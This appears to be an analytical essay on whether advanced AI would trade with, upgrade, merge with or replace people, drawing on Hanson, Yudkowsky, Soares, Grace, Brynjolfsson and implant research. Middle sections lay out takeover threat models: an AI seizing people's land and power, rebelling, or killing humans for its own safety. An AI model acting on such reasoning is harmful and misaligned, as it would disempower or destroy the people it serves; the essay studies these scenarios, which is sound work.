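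The blogger Scott Alexander described some of the consequences in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016). An employer could save a copy of a well-rested surgeon, run it until it gets tired, then delete the tired version and start again from the saved one. Or one upload could take a holiday every day while a thousand copies, made each morning, worked for 24 hours and were then deleted. In that case 99.9 per cent of the uploads would be at work, though all of them would remember a life of almost constant holidays.

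Hanson thinks ending a spur, a copy made for a short task, need not be much worse than forgetting a party because you were drunk. Other copies survive, and only the experiences since the last copying are lost. Many people would call it death. But uploads who agree with Hanson would accept being copied for short tasks, and those who disagree would get less work, so his view would spread among uploads whether or not it is correct.

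Some copies could retire instead of ending. An upload running at a thousandth of normal speed costs about a thousandth as much to run. In Alexander's example, hardware for a full-speed upload costs $100 a year, so the slow one needs ten cents a year, which the interest on $10 of savings at one per cent would cover indefinitely. It would experience about a week every twenty years, and a war or a financial crash could end its retirement after what felt like a few minutes.

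### Would these lives be worth living?

Hanson thinks uploads would be poor, in the sense that nearly all their income would go on staying alive, but that they need never be hungry, ill or in pain and could spend their free time in beautiful virtual worlds. Poverty would carry less shame if almost everyone were poor. Uploads might work 12 hours a day, but they would be copies of people who like working. He asks readers to consider this world from the uploads' point of view before rejecting it, and points out that our own lives would look strange to our ancestors.

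How much free time they would have depends on P, the extra pay in the formula. Bayesian Investor's blog post *The Age of Em* (2016) complains that Hanson doesn't make clear whether wages would be 50 per cent above subsistence or only one per cent. A commenter, apparently Hanson, guessed in reply that ten per cent would be typical. A reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, argued that by Hanson's principles wages should equal the hardware cost, so uploads would have to work at full capacity just to keep running. If each job had many eager candidates, P would probably fall almost to zero, and uploads would then have free time only where it made them work better.

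Alexander worries more about what employers could do to uploads' minds. They could give an upload the equivalent of a powerful stimulant, with no body to suffer side effects and a saved copy to restore if anything went wrong. They might also control its sense of reward directly, so that it never wanted to think about anything except its task. He expects competition to produce workers with almost nothing human left. He adds that plenty of food and full employment don't make a society good, since the dystopia in *Brave New World* had both.

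In *Alexander on Age of Em*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that Alexander undervalues work and underestimates how useful ordinary human habits are. He argues that workers who take breaks get more done, that people whose minds wander notice hidden problems and opportunities, and that love and sex help people form and keep relationships, which also matter for getting ahead at work. He points out that Alexander has a demanding job and writes long essays in his spare time, and doubts that drugs to suppress his other interests would make him more productive.

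This argument is reasonable for the first uploads, whose minds nobody would know how to alter much. It is less convincing for later uploads, because employers could test thousands of changes on identical copies and would need only one version that did the same work on less hardware. Hanson says he isn't offering any long-term assurances.

Caplan objects that employers might use pain to make uploads work. Hanson thinks pain is a poor motivator for skilled work, since employers today rarely use it. Caplan answers that today's workers would quit, but Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't, and fear of execution made them work hard. Hanson's best reply may be that slavery offers little profit when free workers already earn barely more than it costs to keep them running. This removes one reason to enslave uploads, but it wouldn't protect an upload whose owner thought fear would get more work out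 of the same hardware.

Caplan also asks why firms wouldn't copy the most "robot-like" people they could find, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. If they did, the uploads might be content, but Hanson's predictions about their love affairs and religion would mostly be wrong. The profit motive would also bring only a narrow sample of humanity into the machine economy.

### What happens if AI comes first

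This view depends on uploads arriving before AI of similar ability, or being cheaper to run. Hanson acknowledged in a 1994 article that the upload era may end when human-level AI becomes available at a competitive hardware cost, and his book assumes that AI research will be less than halfway to human ability when uploads arrive. He based that assumption partly on conversations with veteran AI researchers, who typically told him that their fields had come five to ten per cent of the way in twenty years. At that rate, the rest would take two to four centuries.

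That estimate has held up poorly, and Alexander had already argued in 2016 that AI would come first. But Hanson made modest claims for the book. In a passage that Slate Star Codex quotes, he expects his analysis to be useful for at least 30 per cent of future situations if his main assumptions hold, and at least 10 per cent overall.

Much of the economics of uploads would also apply to AI. In *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Anders Sandberg points out that workers who can be copied would transform the economy whether they were uploads or AIs. Like uploads, AIs need hardware, and copies of an AI can share the cost of its training. The argument that human wages will collapse therefore doesn't depend on uploads, but the argument for scanning people assumes that the copied workers would be uploads.

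If an AI could do the contract lawyer's job on hardware costing $1,000 a year, competition would push the wage down towards $1,000. An upload that cost $10,000 a year to run would then lose money, even if its scan and training were free, and making a million copies would multiply the loss. Even if uploads had come first and held all the jobs, employers would replace them as soon as the cheaper AI was available.

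A superintelligence would already have software that could do the work, so it could profit from uploading people as workers only if uploads were cheaper to run than any AI it could build for the same job. Even then, it would need to scan only the few hundred or few thousand people whose copies did the work best.

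## The view that an AI would build new minds instead of improving human ones

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that a superintelligence could gain more by taking the resources people live on and using them to make its own workers than by trading with people. This replacement argument is a reply to the common hope that trade will protect people. Even an AI that did every job better than people could gain by paying them to do some jobs, because it would have more valuable uses for its time. A profitable trading partner is worth keeping alive, and perhaps improving. If replacing people is more profitable still, the AI has less economic reason to spare them or upgrade them.

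### What comparative advantage guarantees

The hope depends on comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in making a good if it gives up less of other goods to do so than other producers would. Yudkowsky explains the idea in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little* with two invented countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
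| --- | --- | --- |
| Hours to make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Hours to make 30 of each without trade | 26 | 50 |
| Hours to get 30 of each with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania. To make 30 of each without trade, Freedonia spends 18 hours on hot dogs and 8 on buns, while Sylvania spends 30 and 20. With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns in 16 hours and 15 hot dogs in 9, while Sylvania makes only hot dogs, producing 45 in 45 hours. Freedonia then swaps 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Both countries end up with 30 of each, and Freedonia has saved one hour and Sylvania five.

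Freedonia and Sylvania both gain from trade because they give up different numbers of buns to make a hot dog. In the time each needs to make one, Freedonia could bake 2.25 buns and Sylvania only 1.5. If they trade two buns for each hot dog, Freedonia gives up fewer buns than it would by making the hot dog itself, and Sylvania gets more buns than it could have baked in the same time.

The principle holds however far ahead Freedonia is, but its gain shrinks as its lead grows. If Freedonia worked a thousand times faster at both tasks, Sylvania would still save five hours, but Freedonia would save only 3.6 seconds. Freedonia could easily lose more time than that to any trouble with shipping or checking the hot dogs.

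Yudkowsky makes a similar point in *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a short story in which a mediocre chess player offers to advise a master. The master would need longer to explain a position to him than to solve it alone, and would still have to check his answer. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people could do almost 17 hours of human thinking while it waited one minute for a person to reply. It could use that time for other work, but asking would make sense only if the answer was useful enough to justify the effort.

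### When taking pays better than trading

The hot dog example compares trade with no trade, and assumes that Sylvania keeps its workers and land either way. Trade saves Freedonia one hour of labour. If Freedonia could instead replace the Sylvanians with its own people and feed them from Sylvania's fields, it would gain the 50 hours that Sylvanians used to work for themselves, all at Freedonian speed.

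Conquest is rarely this profitable between modern countries. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* points out that most of a nation's value is in its infrastructure and population, and an invader needs time and effort to rebuild the infrastructure and win over the population. Conquest is more profitable when the land is worth more than the work of the people living on it. Yudkowsky gives the example of Europeans in America. They bought large quantities of furs and deerskins from Native Americans and still took most of the land.

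The same comparison works for energy. Suppose a person who uses 100 watts makes one unit a year of something an AI wants, and a machine makes 100 units a year on the same power. The AI would gain less than one unit a year by trading with the person, because it would have to pay them, but 100 if it took the power and ran a machine. Even if the person worked for nothing, the AI would get 99 fewer units a year by leaving them the power.

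Seizing the power and building the machine would also cost something. If the cost were 500 units, the AI would recover it in about five years. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* adds that an AI with a longer future or greater efficiency would be willing to rebel with a lower chance of success. It concludes that comparative advantage will lead an AI to trade with people who are already protected by guarantees, but won't make people without that protection any safer.

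The ratio of 100 to 1 is invented. It would be about 15 to 1 for machines as efficient as the brain. But if a machine mind needed a 500-watt chip, 100 watts would run it for less than five hours a day, and the person would do more work. The argument therefore depends on machines becoming much more efficient than they are now, which a superintelligence could probably bring about.

### Soares's replacement argument

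Soares argued in general terms in 2023 that an AI would stop trading with people once it could rearrange their matter into a better trading partner, and that people are unlikely to be the best partners that could be made from that matter. He compares people to cows, which farmers keep partly because nobody can yet turn a cow's matter into something more useful. He expects herds to shrink if laboratories learn to grow meat. The replacement for people could also be a drone that works without payment, rather than a trading partner.

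An AI would gain little from the material in human bodies. All the people alive make up less than one part in ten trillion of the Earth's mass, so the land, power and sunlight that support them matter more than their atoms. Soares answers that an indifferent AI wouldn't have to choose between the Sun's energy and the energy in living things, since it could use both. How much a small gain would matter to an AI with a slight preference for people is a separate question.

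He also thinks an AI would want people out of the way for its own safety. People who have built one superintelligence might build another, and killing them might be easier than watching them forever. This reason is weaker for uploads, because an AI could run them on computers it controls and pause them if they caused trouble.

All this assumes that the AI has a use for more resources. An AI that wanted only a few gigawatts could leave people's share alone. Yudkowsky doubts that companies would stop after building an AI like that. He says that if one escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, its maker would call it a failure and build another. This argument doesn't prove that any particular AI would want everything, but a single AI that did would put people's resources at risk.

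### Improving a person or building a new worker

The comparison so far has been between machines and people as they are. Upgrades could make people far more productive, so an AI might do better to upgrade its human partners than to replace them. That would depend on how an upgraded person compares with another copy of software the AI already has.

Let P be the yearly output of an improved person, and M the yearly output of a fresh copy of the software running on the same resources. U is the cost of the scan or surgery, K is the cost of the copy's hardware, and T is the number of years that either would work. Ignoring interest, the AI does better by improving the person only if:

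P > M + (U − K)/T

Suppose the machine makes 100 units a year, as before, the surgery costs 500 units, the hardware costs 100, and both last 20 years. The improved person then has to make more than 120 units a year to be the better investment. Even if an operation raised someone's output from 1 unit to 50, the AI would do better to buy the hardware.

Making many copies of an upload would spread the cost of the scan, as with Hanson's uploaded lawyers, but it wouldn't make uploading worthwhile if each copy produced less than the AI's own software using the same power.

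People have one cost advantage over new minds, which is that they already exist and someone else has paid to raise and educate them. An AI that was short of hardware but had plenty of food and willing adults might find it worth buying an inexpensive improvement, such as a training course or a drug. This advantage would shrink as factories made more machines.

A well-designed economy might also have no good use for human bodies. In *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a character worries that people couldn't tolerate the best temperature or radiation level for a factory, would need food instead of mains electricity, would think and move too slowly, and, above all, would want to get paid. She adds that even an AI that wanted biological workers could clone people with athletes' bodies and geniuses' brains, alter them, and raise them from birth to obey. Growing such workers would take years,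 so an AI that needed workers sooner might still prefer existing adults, but once the clones had grown up, the demand for biological labour would not help the people alive today.

Upgrading a person is therefore harder to justify economically than employing one. An AI might hire people for a while because they are available and cheap, but still have no reason to spend anything on improving them.

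### What could tip the choice towards people

People might offer the AI something that a new copy of its software couldn't, most likely knowledge, legal ownership or the ability to serve customers who insist on a human.

Some knowledge exists only in people's heads. A maintenance engineer may know which valve in an old power station sticks in cold weather. An AI would have reason to pay her for this knowledge, but it could also interview her, watch her work or scan her brain, and every copy of its software would then have the information. If the scan were too difficult to read, the AI might run her upload long enough to ask questions. Her knowledge of the valve gives the AI no reason to keep running her after that, let alone to make her more capable. People keep producing new knowledge about their own wishes and feelings, but this is useful only to someone who wants to please them.

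Legal title could last longer. If people own the land under a planned solar farm, or the law requires a human signature on every contract, an AI that obeys the law has to negotiate with them. It might pay them very well, but it needs their consent, not their labour, so it has little reason to improve their minds unless they ask for that as payment. Once it has bought the land, it doesn't need the seller again. The protection also ends if the law changes or the AI becomes strong enough to ignore it, which would leave the landowners in the same position as Sylvania.

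Customers who want a human are a more durable source of demand. A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless* points out that chess engines play much better than the best human players and cost much less, yet top players still make a living. But this demand is a poor reason to augment anyone, because fans of a human chess champion want to see what an unaugmented brain can do. An implant that doubled her playing strength might end her career. The demand would also disappear if her fans had no money to spend.

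### Grace's reply about ants

People who expect an AI not to trade with humans sometimes say that "we don't trade with ants". The implied reason is that ants are too weak and stupid to have anything to sell, and that we can take whatever they have. *We don't trade with ants* (Katja Grace, 2023) argues that this explanation is wrong.

Ants could do many jobs that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes and the outsides of skyscrapers, chasing other insects off crops, finding leaks inside walls and carrying glue into cracks. They could also leave houses when asked, which would save people the effort of killing them. People could get almost none of this by force, because ants have little to steal besides dirt and crumbs.

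Grace estimates what the ants' work would cost. An ant eats about two milligrams a day, so a million ants need two kilograms of food a day, or roughly $3 of sugar. She raises the wage to $5 to tempt them away from foraging. Meat ants can strip a small animal's carcass at about 70 grams a day, which is more than the crumbs she thinks fall on the floor of a small cafeteria. By her estimate, an ant colony could clean the floor for $5 a day, while a human cleaner in America charges around $35 an hour. Sweeping floors is also one of the jobs where ants have the least advantage over people.

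Humans and ants could both gain from trade, and Grace thinks we miss these gains because we can't tell ants what we want or that we would give them something in return. Ants may also lack the concepts, memory and stable identity needed to keep a promise made five minutes ago. An AI can talk to people, so it won't have this problem. Some of its ideas may be beyond us, but a useful bargain can be very simple. For example, an agreement like "Go over there and we won't kill you" would improve relations between people and ants.

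Grace concedes, however, that although ants can do things people can't, at some point people may no longer be able to do anything AI can't. She expects that people will eventually be less useful to AI than talking ants could be to us. But this needn't happen as soon as AI becomes powerful, so people might keep some niche jobs for a while.

Her argument shows that a weak creature can be worth trading with, but not that the trade will continue once the stronger side can make a substitute. A character in *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* agrees that we would probably find work for ants that could talk and work reliably, but she says this is because we can't yet "build better ants that don't need paying". If a company sold an ant-sized robot that cleaned pipes for a dollar a day, it would replace talking ants that charged $5 a day.

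Getting out of the way is a service that an AI could buy only from the people in its way. It would be worth paying for as long as those people could resist or at least cause delay. But the AI would pay no more than it expected to lose by removing them, and it would need somewhere for them to go. Such a bargain could get people moved to a shelter, but it gives the AI no reason to improve them.

### What happened to horses

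Soares wrote his 2023 post partly in response to Grace's. His example of the horse avoids the problem of communication, because horses understood commands well enough to pull ploughs and carts for thousands of years. Once engines could do that work, the number of horses in the United States still fell from about 20 million around 1912 to about 4.5 million in 1959, though it has partly recovered since.

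In Yudkowsky's version, a horse can always do some work, but the work isn't always worth the hay needed to keep the horse alive. Horses still had a comparative advantage in something after the tractor arrived, but that didn't help them, because farmers could stop feeding them and buy fuel instead.

Farmers also faced a choice between improving an animal and building a machine. Breeders had tried for centuries to produce stronger horses, but a farmer who wanted ten times the pulling power bought a tractor, because engineers could design an engine without starting from a horse's body.

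The comparison with horses has weak points. *AGI will not make labor worthless* links to a follow-up essay which argues that engines were perfect substitutes for horses, while people and AIs will differ enough to specialise. Unlike horses, people can also own machines and learn to use them, as a farmhand who lost his work with horses could learn to drive a tractor. These are good reasons to think that people will cope better with ordinary automation than horses did, but they don't help much if an AI owns the machines and can run them without people.

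Horses were also property. They never agreed to work for hay and couldn't leave. Ricardo's theory assumes that both sides are free to refuse, so it never really described horses. They are therefore a poor model for workers in a market with laws, but a better one for people after an AI has taken control, who would no longer be free to refuse.

### The defence for AI short of superintelligence

Economists who rely on comparative advantage are often talking about much weaker AI. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* notes that AI already competes directly with people at individual tasks such as summarising documents, and that jobs made up only of such tasks are at risk. Whether AI has a comparative advantage in whole jobs is a separate question, because the answer depends on what AI and people each give up by doing them. The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Human life in a post AGI world talk*,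 expects many jobs to still need people, and more leisure instead of mass unemployment. He thinks bringing strong AI into the economy will take more than one or two years but less than 40.

*AGI will not make labor worthless* cites history in support. Over the past three centuries, population growth, cities and better communications have put the average worker in competition with tens or hundreds of millions more people, many of them better at every task, yet the incomes of low-skilled workers rose. A brilliant engineer can't run an assembly line and teach at a university at the same time, so she leaves the assembly line to somebody else. The essay predicts that human-level AIs will also face limits and hand over work for the same reason.

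AIs would leave work for people only while AI labour is scarce. Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, published an online tool in 2025 that divides work between ten people and ten AIs. It always finds something for the people to do, though Krier acknowledged that this would not be enough to make them flourish. The tool leaves work for people because the number of AIs is fixed, which makes their time scarce. If the owner could keep adding AIs until the last one barely covered the cost of its electricity, no work would be left for people. A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless* makes the same objection, saying that if AIs were perfect substitutes for people and needed fewer physical resources, it would make more sense to use the inputs that sustain people to produce more AI labour.

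The historical example also differs from the case of AI because even an employer with no scruples would have saved almost nothing by raising skilled people to replace unskilled ones. Using an unskilled worker's food and housing to raise a skilled worker would have taken at least about twenty years, and the skilled worker would then have needed just as much food and housing.

Some defenders accept this limit. The economist Noah Smith has argued that people will keep finding well-paid work however advanced AI becomes, but he allows that they could be in trouble if they had to outbid AIs for electricity and farmland. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a rebuttal to Smith, objects that models of this kind rest on simplifying assumptions that may fail in a world full of AI. Both sides accept that people and AIs can gain from trade as long as they aren't competing for the same scarce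 inputs, and they differ mainly over how long that will last.

During that period a firm, or an AI, could profit from making people more productive, but the investment would have to pay for itself before machines could do the work more cheaply. If brain surgery costs 500 units and adds 100 units a year to a person's output, the cost takes five years to recover. An investor who expected machines to take over the job in three years would lose 200 units on the surgery and would do better to pay for a training course.

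## The view that joining people to machines would keep them useful

An employer who expects machines to take over a job has little reason to improve the person doing it. But a person joined closely enough to an AI might not have to compete with it, because the pair would improve whenever the AI did. Many people in Silicon Valley call this joining "the merge".

### Why its advocates want a merge

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in *The Merge* (2017), called a merge between people and AI "probably our best-case scenario". He reasoned that if both wanted to be the dominant species, they would conflict, so everyone should want them on one team. Otherwise humanity might be a "biological bootloader" for digital minds, like the small program that starts a computer, then hands over to the main system. Altman thought the merge had already begun with phones and social media, and could continue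 through electrodes in the brain or just through close friendships with chatbots. He has also imagined it ending in uploads. Torres (2026) recalls in a critical essay, *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, that in 2016 Altman called uploading "the full-on-crazy version" and said he would love it.

Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink makes brain implants, worries more about speed. In 2024 he argued, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, that an AI able to communicate at trillions of bits per second would get bored waiting for people, who manage only a few, and would find it "like talking to a tree". He hoped that implants might reach a million bits per second in about five years. In an earlier interview, Axios' *Elon Musk*, he warned that people could end up like gorillas and chimpanzees, which live in small corners of the world because a smarter primate took the rest.

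The entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix, who spent years building AI, added an argument from competition at the TED conference in 2026. In a Politico report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society (2026), he predicts that a colleague will get a brain chip first, and that you will hold out for a while, as you did with the smartphone, then give in because "the advantages of integration will be hard to compete with". He also compared merging with AI to the origin of complex cells about two billion years ago, when one cell took in another, which became the mitochondrion, its power supply. According to a summary of the talk, Recall's *Why Humans Should Merge with AI* (2026), he thinks an AI that stays separate from people will replace them.

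These are mostly reasons for people to want a merge. Hudson (2017), in *We're not in the merge*, a reply to Altman, noticed that the idea "assumes the machines will want to bring us with them". Phoenix's comparison has the same gap. Cells kept their mitochondria because they supplied energy, so it supports a merge only if people can supply something that an AI can't get more cheaply elsewhere. (Mitochondria have also lost most of their genes, which makes them an odd model for people who hope to stay in charge.)

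Firms compete with each other, just as colleagues do. A lawyer with an implant might outdo a colleague without one, but a law firm that used only AI might outdo them both. The pressure to adopt implants that Phoenix describes lasts only while people linked to machines do better than AI alone.

### What economists say about augmentation

In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson makes a more cautious case that doesn't require implants. He distinguishes AI that imitates people from AI that helps them do things they couldn't do before. He argues that imitation makes workers replaceable, so they lose bargaining power and come to depend on whoever controls the machines, while augmentation keeps them necessary, so they can insist on a share of what they help produce. An employer will pay more for a worker with a bulldozer than for one with a shovel, and Brynjolfsson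 attributes much of the more than tenfold rise in wages since 1820 to tools of this kind.

He also thinks augmentation creates more value than automation. If the inventor Daedalus had automated all the work of ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had endless leisure and plenty of clay pots and treatments such as bloodletting, but none of the medicines or machines that people invented later. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods, which also brought new work. In the United States, 60 per cent of workers are now in occupations that didn't exist in 1940.

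Firms may still choose machines that imitate workers over machines that augment them, because swapping a machine into an existing task is simpler than redesigning the business, and labour is usually their largest cost. Brynjolfsson concludes that firms in an unregulated market will automate too much and augment too little.

When Brynjolfsson wrote, machines were far from doing whole jobs. He and two colleagues had examined 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task. For example, an AI might read mammograms better than a radiologist, but the radiologist had 26 other tasks, such as comforting patients. This was good evidence that the AI of the time needed people, but it is little evidence that a superintelligence would, since a superintelligence could do the other 26 tasks and also invent the new goods that required human inventors in the Daedalus example.

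Brynjolfsson argues that part of workers' bargaining power comes from knowledge that is locked in their heads and that nobody else can own. A very good brain implant could weaken that power, just as a brain scan could. Companies are already interested in recordings of brain activity. In Politico's report, reposted by SoylentNews (2026), former UNESCO head Audrey Azoulay compared brain data to crude oil. A company might therefore profit from fitting someone with an implant even if it had no use for that person's work.

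Anton Korinek, who wrote the survey of growth models with Trammell, expects enhancement to divide people. In a Darden School of Business article from about 2019, he describes two scenarios from his work with the economist Joseph Stiglitz. In one, the richest people enhance themselves until they are effectively a separate species. In the other, machines run their own economy, which doesn't need people. In both, the enhanced humans or the machines become far more productive than everyone else and take a growing share of scarce resources, and most ordinary people fall below subsistence.

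Korinek's first scenario, like Phoenix, treats staying unenhanced as a disadvantage, but merging with machines there protects only the people who can get the enhancements. Even they are protected only if an enhanced human can keep up with an AI that has no human attached.

### When a person adds something to the pair

A person is worth including in a human-machine pair only if

value of the pair's work − value of the machine's work alone > cost of the person

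A person can be useful alongside a machine that is better than she is, just as a proofreader who could never write a novel may still improve one. But the person has to improve the result by more than her pay plus the value of any time the machine loses waiting for her.

Suppose an AI takes an hour to write a report worth $100. An editor then spends six minutes on it and raises its value to $120. She earns $50 an hour, so her six minutes cost $5. The AI can't start the next report until she has finished, because each report builds on the last.

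| AI's time per report | AI alone earns | AI with the editor earns, after her pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 minutes | $100 an hour | $105 an hour |
| 6 minutes | $1,000 an hour | $575 an hour |
| 36 seconds | $10,000 an hour | $1,045 an hour |

The editor's work is equally good in every row and adds $20 to each report. She is worth having at first, but once the AI is ten times faster, waiting for her loses more than she adds. When it is a hundred times faster, she would have to do her six minutes of work in about seven seconds to break even.

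A faster link would shorten only part of this delay. If she spends one of her six minutes typing and five reading and thinking, a perfect implant would remove only the minute of typing. In the middle row, the pair would then earn about $632 an hour instead of $575, which is still much less than $1,000.

In many jobs the machine doesn't have to wait for the person, so slowness alone wouldn't make the person useless. If the reports were unrelated, the AI could write others while the editor worked. She could still improve ten an hour at a profit of $15 each, and the AI could hire more editors as it got faster. But faster production would probably push down the price of reports. If the price fell from $100 to $10 and she still added 20 per cent to a report's value, her six minutes of work would be worth $2 and cost $5. She would also lose her job if the AI stopped making mistakes worth $5 to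 correct.

Experiments on human-AI teams fit this picture fairly well. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments comparing people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to help where people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse where the AI was better. The teams did relatively well at creating things, such as text, and badly at making decisions. The experiments used AI from 2023 or earlier, so the averages are out of date. The losses in tasks where the AI was already better are more relevant to a superintelligence, though better-designed teams might avoid some of them.

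### Ten bits a second

Musk believes that people think faster than they can speak or type. Neuroscientists have since offered evidence that the mind itself is slow. In *The unbearable slowness of being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second, while the senses take in about a billion.

The smaller number measures how quickly a person determines what happens next in a task. A very fast typist, for example, might type ten characters a second. Each character in ordinary English carries roughly one bit because it is partly predictable from those before it, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Hitting a key harder adds no bits because it doesn't change the text. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* (2026) explains that Zheng and Meister averaged figures for activities including speaking, reading, memorising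 digits and solving a Rubik's cube. The larger number comes from the eye, where six million light-sensitive cones each send about 270 bits per second.

If the limit is in the brain, a faster connection won't remove it. Scientific American reports that the researchers call the feeling of having endless simultaneous thoughts "the Musk illusion". They suggest, half jokingly, that typing through a future Neuralink implant may be only as fast as a phone call, even with a huge number of channels.

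The estimate is disputed and may be too low for some activities. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, published by the implant maker Paradromics, Matt Angle puts the limit at less than 50 bits per second across many tasks. The difference hardly matters for Musk's argument, because even a person who reached his megabit per second would communicate a million times more slowly than an AI sending a terabit per second.

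A more serious objection is that all these measurements come from people using their bodies. A faster stream of plans or meanings might exist inside the brain, where such tests can't detect it. Boxuan Jiang, a biomedical engineer in Shanghai, accepts this possibility in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) but doubts that the stream is faster by orders of magnitude. Jiang points out that mammals' brains have grown several thousandfold over evolution while the rhythms of their activity have hardly changed. One proposed reason is that muscles work at much the same speed in all mammals, and a brain has to keep time with the muscles it controls. Thinking a thousand times faster would take a brain outside the conditions in which it evolved.

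Jiang also distinguishes what an implant can record from what a person means. A word may become active in the brain's language areas because someone is about to say it, has just read it or is trying not to say it. The implant's data doesn't become a message until the person chooses one of the candidate words. More electrodes would make the recording more detailed, and good prediction could reduce the number of choices the person has to make, but they would still have to approve the result.

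Sending information into the brain is hard for other reasons. Jiang argues that an implant can't copy physical skills from one person to another. A pianist's brain activity fits her own hands, muscles and hearing, and the same pattern in another person's brain would send instructions that don't fit that person's body. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could write facts into the brain. In Recall's summary, Phoenix says that implants with up to a million connections might let people learn a language in an afternoon or a skill overnight.

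### What implants can do now

Noland Arbaugh, a quadriplegic man from Arizona, became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant in January 2024. *The Merge*, Vance's article for LIFE, describes how a surgeon removed a circle of Arbaugh's skull and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. A device about the size of a quarter sends the signals to a computer, so he can move a cursor, browse the web and play chess by thinking about it. Before the implant, he tapped a screen with a stick held in his mouth.

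According to Neuralink figures relayed by the enthusiast site ElonX in *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*, Arbaugh reached 9.51 bits per second in 2024 with only 15 per cent of his electrodes working. Musk said that year that a second patient had about 400 working electrodes. In a 2026 study, *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, an ordinary mouse carried about 5 to 6 bits per second, while Brainfingers, a device worn on the head, carried less than half a bit. These results suggest that an implant can give a paralysed person roughly the same control over a cursor as other people have. The tests differed, though, so Arbaugh's score doesn't prove that he could beat someone using a mouse.

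Paradromics' *Think Fast* claims that the company's implant transfers more than 200 bits per second on a test that the company designed and has invited its rivals to use. This rate measures how much information the device can transfer, and doesn't show that anyone can make decisions 20 times faster than Zheng and Meister's estimate. Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential* argues that slow behaviour is no reason to build slow implants. This is plausible, since an implant may have to record a lot of brain activity to work out accurately what a person is trying to say. Jiang notes that recent implants can decode attempted speech at high rates. This would be a huge improvement for someone who can't speak, but it would only bring them up to the speed of people who can.

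Some technologists have much larger ambitions for brain-computer interfaces. Olson reported in *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price* (January 2026) that Musk planned to increase production of Neuralink's implants so that people could keep pace with superintelligent AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on superintelligence, wanted to delay having children until such implants could make them smarter. In September 2026 the inventor Ray Kurzweil joined Subsense, a startup that hopes to connect brains to computers with nanoparticles taken through the nose, and said that he wanted to merge the smartphone with the brain (Fortune, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, 2026). In May, Politico had called brain implants "still quite nascent". Nothing that existing implants do for their users suggests that one would make a healthy person a better partner for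 an AI.

### Direction, judgement and a faster brain

When Lex Fridman asked what use a superintelligence would have for people, Musk suggested that they might be a "source of will". He didn't mention their work. In his view, the limbic system, an older part of the brain concerned with appetite and emotion, produces desires, and the much more intelligent cortex works out how to satisfy them. Phones and computers already form a third layer that serves the other two, and a benign AI might serve them as well.

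Supplying goals is a better argument for people's usefulness than speed, because giving direction takes very little information. At one bit per character, the instruction "cure malaria" takes about a second to send at 10 bits per second. A person could use an ordinary keyboard to set goals for a machine that thought a million times faster. But the cortex serves the limbic system because the two evolved together in one body, whereas an AI would serve people only if its makers had built it to. An AI that already had its own goals would have no use for goals supplied by people.

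Judging work takes longer than directing it, because someone has to read the result and decide whether it is what they wanted. People can probably keep doing this profitably for some time, as long as AI makes mistakes they can catch and the work is valuable enough to justify the delay. During that period Brynjolfsson's advice is sound, and both firms and an AI could gain from giving people better tools and training. Very little of this requires surgery, and a good screen and a clear summary may save an editor more time than an implant would.

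To keep up with a superintelligence permanently, a person would need a brain that formed and checked its intentions thousands of times faster. Adding more electrodes wouldn't achieve that, so engineers would have to replace or speed up the tissue that does the thinking. Whether the original person would survive the change is a separate question. The comparison with building a new worker would also apply again, because an AI that cared solely about output would keep the human part only if the new hardware did worse without it.

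## The view that a little goodwill is enough because people cost so little

Paul Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt think a superintelligence might keep people alive even if they were of no use to it, because doing so would take a tiny share of its resources. Christiano's lower estimate of what an AI would gain by killing everyone was a trillionth of its resources. The same share of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and he pointed out that people would happily spend more than that on all sorts of goals, such as helping aliens, treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they don't believe in. An AI with even one such preference in people's favour would have enough reason to spare them.

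### The energy people need

If an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors and left a gap for the Earth, it would lose about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. People need far less than that. Eight billion human bodies use 0.8 terawatts (a terawatt is a trillion watts). If crops turn about one per cent of sunlight into food, feeding those bodies takes about 80 terawatts of sunlight. Eight billion uploads would use 0.16 terawatts on hardware as efficient as the brain.

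| What the AI keeps going | Power in terawatts | Share of the Sun's output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole Earth in sunlight | 174,000 | 4.5 × 10^−10 |
| Eight billion bodies, fed from crops | 80 | 2 × 10^−13 |
| Eight billion bodies, fed with no losses | 0.8 | 2 × 10^−15 |
| Eight billion uploads | 0.16 | 4 × 10^−16 |

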